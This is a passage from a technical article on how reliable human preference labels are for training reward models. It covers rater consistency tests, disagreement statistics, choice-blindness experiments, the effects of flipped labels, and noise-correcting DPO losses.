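| Same rater, same pair, later | The rater often picks the other response | Whether a stable label is right |
| Several raters, same pair | Raters split even where one response looks clearly better | Whether the minority is careless or has different tastes |
| Same pair, order swapped | The rater sticks to one side of the screen | Habits tied to the response, such as favouring length |
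| Same pair, question reworded | Choices shift though the meaning is the same | Which wording gets closer to the rater's view |
| Confidence against known answers | Confident labels are right no more often than unsure ones | How reliable confidence is on matters of taste |

### Asking the same rater again

In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten raters preferred the same response after three days in 68.0% of the 75 comparisons. They could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change. As expected, they kept their preference more often for "much better" labels (73.9%) than for "slightly better" ones (58.6%), but the difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

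Leaving ties aside, a repeat rate of 68% can arise in different ways. Raters might pick their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), in which case every label carries some information. Or they might have a firm opinion on 36% of pairs and guess on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.68), in which case nearly two-thirds of the labels carry none. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both predict three matching labels 52% of the time. Looking at which pairs change is more useful. If the changes are mostly on pairs that other raters also find close, the raters are probably reading properly.

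### Asking several raters

Repeats also help to explain disagreement between raters. Suppose 73% of labels on a pair favour response A.

| Explanation | Two raters agree | One rater repeats the label |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks A 73% of the time | 61% | 61% |
| 73% of raters always pick A, the rest always pick B | 61% | 100% |

Raters differ mainly by chance if they repeat their own labels about as often as they agree with each other, but if they repeat them much more often, they have different tastes or understand the question differently. The raters in Qiu and colleagues' study of response similarity seem closer to the second case. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with its order reversed, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed little about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33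 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although most of their ratings were within a point of each other. Preferences may be less stable than these similarity ratings.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disagreement in two preference datasets. They counted a pair as divided if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had a strong preference. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

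These rates depend on the format and the number of raters. Four people compared each MultiPref pair directly, while three to five people scored the HelpSteer2 responses separately. If every rater independently picks the better response 73% of the time, three raters will split on 59% of pairs and four will split on 71%. Agreement between two randomly chosen raters is easier to compare across datasets.

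Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
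| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so it's easy to see why people would disagree. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. But a careless rater could also have caused the split, and reading the pair can't rule that out. Giving the same raters the divided pairs again would show whether each rater keeps the same preference.

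Later work has found substantial disagreement among experts too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

A model trained on these labels can exceed 71.4% accuracy, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound. Suppose five out of six experts favour one response on every pair. Two random experts then agree 72% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a random expert 83% of the time.

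Many papers report a statistic called kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43. Kappa can be misleading when one label is much more common. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use remembered preferences, one person accepted all 200 pairs and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. This doesn't show whether they could recognise a bad pair, because there were almost none. Randomising the order of responses avoids this problem for preferences by keeping the labels "first" and "second" about equally common.

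*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. Split-half reliability was 0.966 without an advertising label and 0.975 with one, so similar raters would probably produce the same overall preferences. High reliability of this kind doesn't rule out noise in single labels, because errors average out within each half, or a bias that most raters share, because it would appear in both halves.

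A designer can check whether raters apply the intended standard by comparing their labels with written rules. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o judge pairs of responses against 21 principles, one at a time. When at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, human raters still chose the other in 28.9% of these pairs in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These aren't error rates, because the principles came from a different project and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. A developer could run the same comparison with the rules its raters received, then have an expert review the pairs where the labels and rules conflict.

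### Swapping the order and rewording the question

A rater who changes their label when a pair's order is reversed may be reacting to the new order or may just be unsure, so the designer also needs to repeat some pairs in their original order for comparison. Suppose raters repeat 80% of their labels when the order is unchanged and 70% when it is reversed. The difference suggests that position affects about a tenth of repeats. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 290 repeats of each kind.

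Changed labels can also show whether raters favour one side of the screen. When a rater changes their label on a reversed pair, they have picked the same side twice. Suppose this happens 30 times, 22 times on the right and 8 on the left. Random changes would usually split more evenly, so the raters probably favour the right. The designer should also count each rater's changes separately, because one rater's habit of choosing the left can hide another's habit of choosing the right.

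Rewording the instructions needs the same comparison. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten people scored answers under differently worded instructions, with 650 items in total. Nobody saw the same item twice in a row with different instructions. The paper reports human agreement at a kappa of 0.80 and a change of 0.07 from rewording. It also cites an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines reduced agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, even though raters confirmed the task was the same. Both changes are fairly small, but the first study used scores, and neither result shows how much rewording would shift a choice between two responses.

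Ghafouri and colleagues examined how rewording a prompt affects its ratings, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

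Because no prompts were repeated unchanged, we can't tell how much of the difference in scores came from the wording. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the wording evidently didn't push most people in the same direction. On the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so wording probably mattered more there, unless raters saw a real difference between the two requests. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

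### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A designer can check raters' calibration on golden questions. The table uses invented numbers for 200 answers, with confidence given as a percentage.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |
| 65% | 50 | 31 | 62% | 3 points |
| 75% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 7 points |
| 85% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 15 points |
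| 95% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 25 points |

These raters are right 64.5% of the time but 72.5% confident on average, so they are overconfident by 8 points. Their confidence is still somewhat informative, because accuracy rises with it from 55% to 70%. But answers given with 95% confidence are no more accurate than those given with 85%, so a developer shouldn't give them extra weight. The last row has only 20 answers, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%, but that whole range is below the raters' stated confidence of 95%.

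Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence ratings useful. If raters who were right 64.5% of the time reported 64.5% confidence in every label, they would be perfectly calibrated on average, but the developer couldn't tell their good labels from their bad ones. The worst case is when accuracy falls as confidence rises, as it did among people who received no feedback in the experiment on AI-written Czech texts.

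Raters may be well calibrated on golden questions but badly calibrated on harder pairs, so the golden questions should vary in difficulty. For matters of taste, the designer can show raters the same pairs again and check whether they repeat their confident labels more often than their unsure ones. This tests only whether confidence predicts a stable label, since there is no correct label to predict.

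### When raters have no opinion to report

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost randomly over time. Researchers call an answer without a real opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues place preference labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, and add a category for measurement faults.

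| Type of answer | What is behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | Large changes on repeated items | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a confusing task | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
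| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may be weak | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

Designers can test whether labels are reliable by repeating questions, rewording them, swapping the order of the options, and comparing a rater's answers across questions about the same value. For example, someone who strongly values privacy should favour it in questions about both medical records and school records. None of these checks will detect a rater who consistently misunderstands "helpful". To find that problem, designers have to ask raters what they think the word means or compare how different groups use it.

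The researchers applied the categories to 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models. In each case, one person had given the same response scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive.

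The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this result is partly circular because they used the type of content to decide the category. The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers picked them for their inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar prompts, but this probably overstates the problem. They matched prompts but not responses, and the responses differed in about half of the 136 conflicts they list.

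### Whether filtering removes noise or minority views

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering for consistency can therefore raise a dataset's harm scores as well as reduce noise.

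But the raters they removed weren't necessarily unreliable. People in PluriHarms didn't rate identical prompts twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores

Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to severe. One rater scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, a variance of 14. Another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a variance of 800. If random sets of each rater's scores also have a variance of 800, dividing by that figure gives the first rater an inconsistency of about 0.02 and the second an inconsistency of 1, the value expected from random grouping. But the second rater may be distinguishing more carefully between mild and severe cruelty, and might give the same scores next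 week.

If a strict rater scores nearly every harmful prompt close to 100, those scores can't vary much within a theme. This could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores. The paper instead treats the permissive scores as less stable, and its data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Filtering raters by consistency also changes verdicts, whichever half is kept. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority's verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Repeating the simulations with randomly chosen halves would show how many flips to expect from changing the group of raters alone.

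Demographics, politics and personality explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably didn't remove one easily identified group. It could still have removed a minority view that isn't tied to a demographic group. In the paper's statistical model, the theme accounts for more than four times as much variance as the rater. This suggests that reviewing the themes and their instructions may help more than removing raters.

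A designer can learn more about the flagged raters by having them rate exactly the same items again. If they give the same lower scores, they hold a different view, which filtering would remove. If their scores vary widely, the labels are mostly noise. Consistency on repeated items is a fairer basis for filtering than agreement with the majority, which penalises anyone with an unusual opinion.

Even filtering raters by their consistency on repeated items can favour people with strong views. Suppose two raters' scores each vary by ten points either way. A rater who usually scores 52 will sometimes fall below 50 and switch from "harmful" to "harmless", while one who usually scores 90 never will. A filter that counts switches removes the moderate rater, even though both are equally noisy. Before dropping anyone, designers should compare the choices of the raters they would remove with those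 of the raters they would keep. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

### When raters don't notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice has been replaced. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response the worker had rejected.

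Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose one that mentioned Venus and the Devil. After the swap, the rater praised the other response for giving "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

Wu takes the results as evidence that preference labels depend heavily on how developers collect them. But failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the first choice was unstable. The swap came after the choice, and the page showed only one response, so raters couldn't compare the two again. They might have forgotten which text they picked, thought both were good, or assumed the website was right.

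The raters' written reasons support this more cautious reading. In 34.5% of the swaps, raters didn't report the swap but gave a reason that matched the response they had originally chosen. The reason matched the substituted response in 21.0% and was too vague to trace in 35.5%. Among unreported swaps with a traceable reason, 62% of the reasons therefore matched the original choice. Language models did most of this classification, with some manual checking, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

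A direct test of stability would show both responses again and ask for a new choice. Wu leaves this test to future work. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which misleading people about which face they had chosen influenced their later choices. This is evidence that false information can change a preference, but the preference may have been stable beforehand.

In the same experiment, raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This could reflect close pairs, different tastes, or careless work in either set of labels.

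The swaps show that developers can't rely on raters to catch software errors. If a bug records the rejected response as the chosen one, the rater may not notice it on a confirmation page, and the rater's written reason may fit either response. Developers can send a few test choices through the whole system and check that the stored records match what they selected.

### Changes in a rater's state during the work

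If raters all change in the same way, they can keep agreeing with each other while their labels drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing labels for shifts caused by raters' emotions, attention or stress. They suggest, for example, that people working under sustained strain may start to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to practical help.

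If a share *f* of labels comes from raters in such a state, and that state changes their probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability changes by *f* × δ. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. An even split would then become 53 to 47, which adds 0.12 to the Bradley–Terry score gap. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift.

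Shared conditions also reduce how much information each additional rater provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling, so 0.1 is an assumed value that shows how large the effect could be.

The audit looks for choices that drift during a session, shift more on distressing topics, or change for many raters at once, for instance after a new policy. It also checks whether changes in the prompts, models or instructions could explain the pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tried the audit on real raters. Their planned pilot measures the emotional style of responses from three versions of a public AI model, which can test their measures of style but can't show that raters' stress caused anything. Most of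 the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation.

A designer can run a simpler test by showing the same pairs to randomly chosen raters early in the session and to the rest late. If the late choices differ from the early ones, the cause could be stress, tiredness or practice. Giving a random subset of raters a break before the late pairs would help separate these causes, since rest should reduce tiredness but shouldn't undo what raters have learned.

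## What unreliable labels do to the reward model

How much harm unreliable labels do in training depends on how many there are, but even more on whether the errors are random or keep favouring the same kind of response.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose a fault reverses a random share *e* of the labels. If raters prefer response A to response B with probability *p*, the share of labels for A becomes:

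(1 − 2*e*) × *p* + *e*

With *p* at 73% and *e* at 20%, A gets 64% of the labels. The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from 1 to 0.57, but A still scores higher. The order stays the same as long as the fault reverses fewer than half of the labels. At exactly half, the labels for every pair split evenly and carry no information.

Large reward gaps shrink the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, a gap of 0.2 falls to 0.12 and a gap of 3 falls to 1.2. No response can get more than 80% of the labels, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.4, however bad the other response is.

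Collecting more labels makes up for random flips. For the 73% pair, it takes about 54 labels instead of 20 to tell which response is better, again requiring a gap of twice its standard error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation with 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noise-free answer. The results followed the same trend as with noise-free labels, though slightly less tightly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

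### Errors that all point the same way

A decoy, a habit of choosing the longer response, or feedback that teaches raters a house style can bias many labels in the same direction. Suppose response A is slightly better than response B, so 55% of careful raters would choose it, but B is longer. The table compares two faults that each affect 20% of the labels.

| Fault | Labels for A | Fitted gap | A ahead after 100 labels | A ahead after 10,000 labels |
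|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed at random | 53% | 0.12 | 73% of the time | Almost always |
| Labels given to the longer response | 44% | −0.24 | 11% of the time | Almost never |

The second fault changes only 11% of all labels, compared with 20% for the first, because some of the affected raters would have chosen B anyway. Yet it reverses the order, and collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

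Training the language model against these scores can magnify a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a bias that adds Δ to a score gap multiplies the ideal trained model's odds of writing the favoured response instead of the other by exp(Δ / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the earlier example of strained raters, the bias added 0.12 to the gap, so with λ at 0.1 the odds would more than triple. Nobody has measured this effect in a real training run.

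Random flips are easier to compensate for than a preference for length, which no single setting of the penalty can undo. Random flips shrink all small gaps by nearly the same proportion, so in principle a developer could weaken the penalty to match.

### Wu's experiments with flipped labels

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment showed that raters rarely notice a swapped choice, also tested how swapped labels affect training. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Before training, Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. Wu ran each version of the experiment with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

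The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one, fell quickly. Wu estimates that it halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, fell much more slowly. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, a loss of 17.4 points.

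If a reward model fitted the label shares perfectly, flipping 25% of the labels would halve small score gaps, and flipping 15% would halve a gap of 3. DeBERTa's result is within this range but Gemma's isn't, which suggests that Gemma's scores didn't match the label shares exactly.

Although accuracy stayed stable, DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels flipped ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on unflipped labels. Most of these changes cancelled out, because some turned wrong answers into right ones and others did the reverse. Two models trained on the same labels with different seeds would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the flips may not explain all 11%.

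Wu reports that the models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Labels flipped half the time contain no information about length, so the 0.39 must come from the model or the training rather than the raters' preferences.

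Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to flip by margin. Flipping the highest-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, while flipping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. After the low-margin flips, DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the version trained on unflipped labels, compared with 23% after the high-margin flips.

This result is surprising because reversing every label on a pair that splits 55 to 45 moves A's share by only 10 points, while reversing them on a pair that splits 95 to 5 moves it by 90. Wu argues that close pairs provide a disproportionate part of what a reward model learns. Another possible explanation is that a low margin doesn't always mean raters are divided. The model may have failed to detect a difference that is obvious to people, and it would learn a lot from correct labels on such pairs. Someone should repeat the experiment with pairs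 ranked by how raters actually split.

### The best-of-N test

Wu also ran a best-of-N test, because a margin matters only if it affects what the language model writes. A Gemma model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then selected the response it scored highest from sets of N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the selected responses.

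By that measure, picking with a reward model trained on unflipped labels improved the responses by 0.335. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped, and with 50% flipped, the model did effectively no better than picking at random. But the scores every reward model gave its own picks kept rising as it chose from larger sets.

When a reward model picks the highest-scoring of several responses, the top score tends to rise with the number of responses, even if the scores are random. With normally distributed scores, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore see progress whether or not the responses improve. Asking people to compare a sample of the picks with random responses would show whether the picks are better.

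The test measures agreement with another reward model, not quality as people judge it. The reference model was trained on the same HH-RLHF labels, so it shares any bias in them, and a model trained on similar labels is bound to score well against it.

Other limits apply to all of Wu's training experiments. Both reward models were small by current standards, and larger ones may tolerate more flipped labels or learn subtler shortcuts. The main experiment flipped labels at random, but real errors are less evenly spread. Wu also used only one dataset, HH-RLHF, whose labels already contained errors. Researchers agreed with its raters about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers 10–15% label noise. If both groups made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%.

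### Why other studies call reward models robust

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

Their explanation fits Wu's results. As more labels were flipped, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the same side of it. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it hardly changes when a predicted 73% becomes 64%, even though the margin shrinks.

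Keeping 90% of the best accuracy can also sound better than it is, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The worst result was for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, which kept 79% of the best accuracy. If the best accuracy was around 65%, that model would be close to guessing.

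Other tests find harm at lower levels. In *PaTaRM* (2025), the best RewardBench score of a Bradley–Terry reward model fell steadily when 10–20% of labels were flipped. Flipped labels also harm methods without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO was among the most sensitive of the methods it tested. A developer can therefore lose quality in the final model well before accuracy on a test set drops enough to reveal a problem.

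### Several labels per pair

If three raters each make independent random errors 20% of the time on a pair with a clear answer, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. In the earlier example, voting raises A's share from 53% to 54.5% when the errors are random. When the errors favour length, voting lowers it from 44% to 41%, because voting increases the share of whichever response already has most of the labels.

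Taking a majority vote on one pair isn't always the best use of three labels. When raters are almost evenly split on a pair, the majority of three labels carries about 2.25 times as much information as one label, while one label on each of three such pairs carries three times as much in total. Keeping the three votes separate avoids this loss, but labelling new pairs also trains the reward model on more kinds of response. Repeated labels are most useful for checking raters and building a test set.

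Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two steps. Dropping the outlying labels and these pairs raised a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most, from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing near-ties as well raised it to 0.878. Removing disagreement always raises agreement, so these figures don't show that the remaining labels are closer to what users want. A fairer test would be to train one reward model on the filtered labels and another on all of them, then compare both with new human choices.

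### Weighting by strength or confidence

If raters say how much better the chosen response is, the developer can use their answers in training in several ways. In the table, *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Method | Loss for one label | Treatment of "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −ln σ(gap − *m*) | Requires a wider gap |
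| Weight | −*m* × ln σ(gap) | Counts as three labels |
| Soft label | −*q* × ln σ(gap) − (1 − *q*) × ln σ(−gap) | Counts mostly for the winner, such as *q* = 95% |
| Learned thresholds | −ln P(the step the rater chose) | Corresponds to the widest gaps, with cut-offs learned from the data |

When strong preferences are given more weight, the score no longer measures only how many raters prefer each response. Suppose 73 raters call A slightly better and 27 call B much better. Counting each strong label three times gives B 81 votes to A's 73, so the less popular response wins. This may be right if B avoids a serious danger that most raters overlooked, but wrong if the 27 raters just tend to choose the ends of the scale.

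In Wang and colleagues' experiment, weighting improved on plain Bradley–Terry, but the margin made no difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared all four methods using two human-labelled datasets and three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average RewardBench scores. It uses the symmetric version of the thresholds, in which the cut-offs are the same whichever response wins.

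| Dataset and base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

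Learned thresholds had the highest average but did best in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. This comparison left out plain Bradley–Terry, so it is better evidence for how to use strength than for whether to use it. A separate test did include plain Bradley–Terry, but only for Llama with HelpSteer2, one of the six combinations. There, learned thresholds made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry.

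Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their method performed well when they replaced 25% of the labels with random ones. This is milder than flipping 25%, because a random label often points the same way as the original. If all seven steps are equally likely, replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of them.

*ResponseRank* also infers preference strength from response time, because people often answer faster when their preference is stronger. Some raters are slower than others, so it ranks comparisons by speed separately for each rater. In simulations with invented response times, it matched plain Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. Real raters also take longer over long responses, so the developer may need to group comparisons by length as well as by rater.

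Using raters' confidence can also count the same doubt twice. Suppose 73% of raters prefer output A to output B, and each correctly reports 73% confidence. The split already reflects their doubt, so if the developer also turns each label into a soft label of 73%, A's share falls to 61% and the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.43. Confidence weights also assume that confident labels are more accurate, which the developer can first check on golden questions.

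### Losses that correct for noise

If the developer knows the share of flipped labels, a change to the loss can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives this version for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − *e*) × loss for the label − *e* × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2*e*)

In the example with 20% flips, A got 64% of the labels instead of 73%. The correction counts each label 1.33 times and subtracts a third of a label for the opposite choice. On average, this restores A's share to 73%. At 50% flips, the labels are random and the formula divides by zero.

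The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the developer assumes 30% flips when the true rate is 20%, A's corrected share becomes about 84% and the gap 1.7 instead of 1. Estimates of the real rate vary widely. The textbook suggests a range of 5–20% for most datasets, while *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) puts the possible rate at over 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of HH-RLHF's labels as noisy. But a flagged label isn't necessarily a mistake. If every pair had a gap of 0.45, 39% of labels would favour the lower-scored response even if raters made no errors.

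Label smoothing looks similar but has the opposite effect, shrinking the gap further. It treats each label as, say, 80% for the chosen response and 20% for the other, which guards against overconfidence. In the same example, it would reduce the gap from 0.57 to 0.33.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared these methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than those of a model trained with plain DPO on unflipped labels.

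| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Loss corrected for the known rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods adjust pairs individually. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues developed, gives each label a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1:

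P(the recorded label) = *w* × P(chosen response wins) + (1 − *w*) × P(rejected response wins)

Training uses a label as given when its weight is 1, ignores it at ½ and reverses it at 0. Each weight starts at 1 and falls only when the model being trained strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO instead estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or should have been a tie, and combines the losses for those three cases.

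Both methods, trained on labels that included flips, beat plain DPO trained on unflipped labels. They also beat plain DPO when no flips were added (52.8% for RW-DPO and 53.8% for PLC-DPO), so finding the flips can't fully explain the benefit. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over flipped and unflipped labels as if at random, and still did as well as RW-DPO. Part of the benefit may come from relying less on labels that are hard for the model to fit, or from fixing errors already in UltraFeedback.

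There is also a limit to what any method can learn from one label. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true score gap will misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap)). That is 27% for a gap of 1 but only 5% for a gap of 3, because a mistake on a close pair looks just like an honest minority choice.

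In the researchers' simulations, none of these methods helped much when the labelling errors were systematic. Each simulated preference was a set of weights on several features, and the researchers measured the angle between the true and estimated weights. When label flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the error was about 34 degrees for plain DPO and 32 for RW-DPO. With all the flips corrected, the error was 9 degrees.

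*When Human Preferences Flip* addresses such errors directly by using features of each pair to estimate the chance that its label was flipped. Its method outperformed the others in the paper's own tests with artificial flips. To use it against a length bias, a developer has to include length among the features and decide how much of the raters' preference for longer responses is legitimate. That can't be determined from the labels, but golden questions in which the longer response is wrong would help.

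### Reversing labels that a model disputes

Some teams go further and reverse suspicious labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, as estimated by its ten reward models, harmed training, and that reversing their labels improved accuracy. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that its model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a summarisation dataset. DPO then produced better models from both datasets.

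These results seem to conflict with Wu's, where reversing low-margin labels nearly destroyed the signal, but the two sets of results may concern different kinds of pairs. A pair has a negative margin when the model scores the rejected response clearly higher, and a margin near zero when it scores both responses about the same. Reversing the label brings the data into line with the model only when the margin is clearly negative.

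The method assumes that when the model and the rater disagree, the model is right more often. If the model has learned to favour longer responses, its predictions will contradict many correct labels that favour shorter ones, and reversing those labels will strengthen the bias. Showing new raters a sample of the pairs in disagreement, without the original label or the model's prediction, would reveal which is usually right.

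### Modelling each rater

A developer who knows who gave each label can estimate one reliability weight, *w*, per rater instead of one per label. Luo and colleagues trace this approach to Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that otherwise uses the same formula as theirs. On a pair with a clear answer, one label from a rater with a weight of 0.9 is stronger evidence than five from raters with a weight of 0.6. A rater who misreads the scale and reverses every label gets a weight near 0, and those labels are still useful because the formula reverses them back.

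Estimating the weights requires enough labels from each rater, preferably on pairs that others have also judged. Weighting also penalises raters whose tastes are unusual but stable, as does filtering by agreement with the majority.

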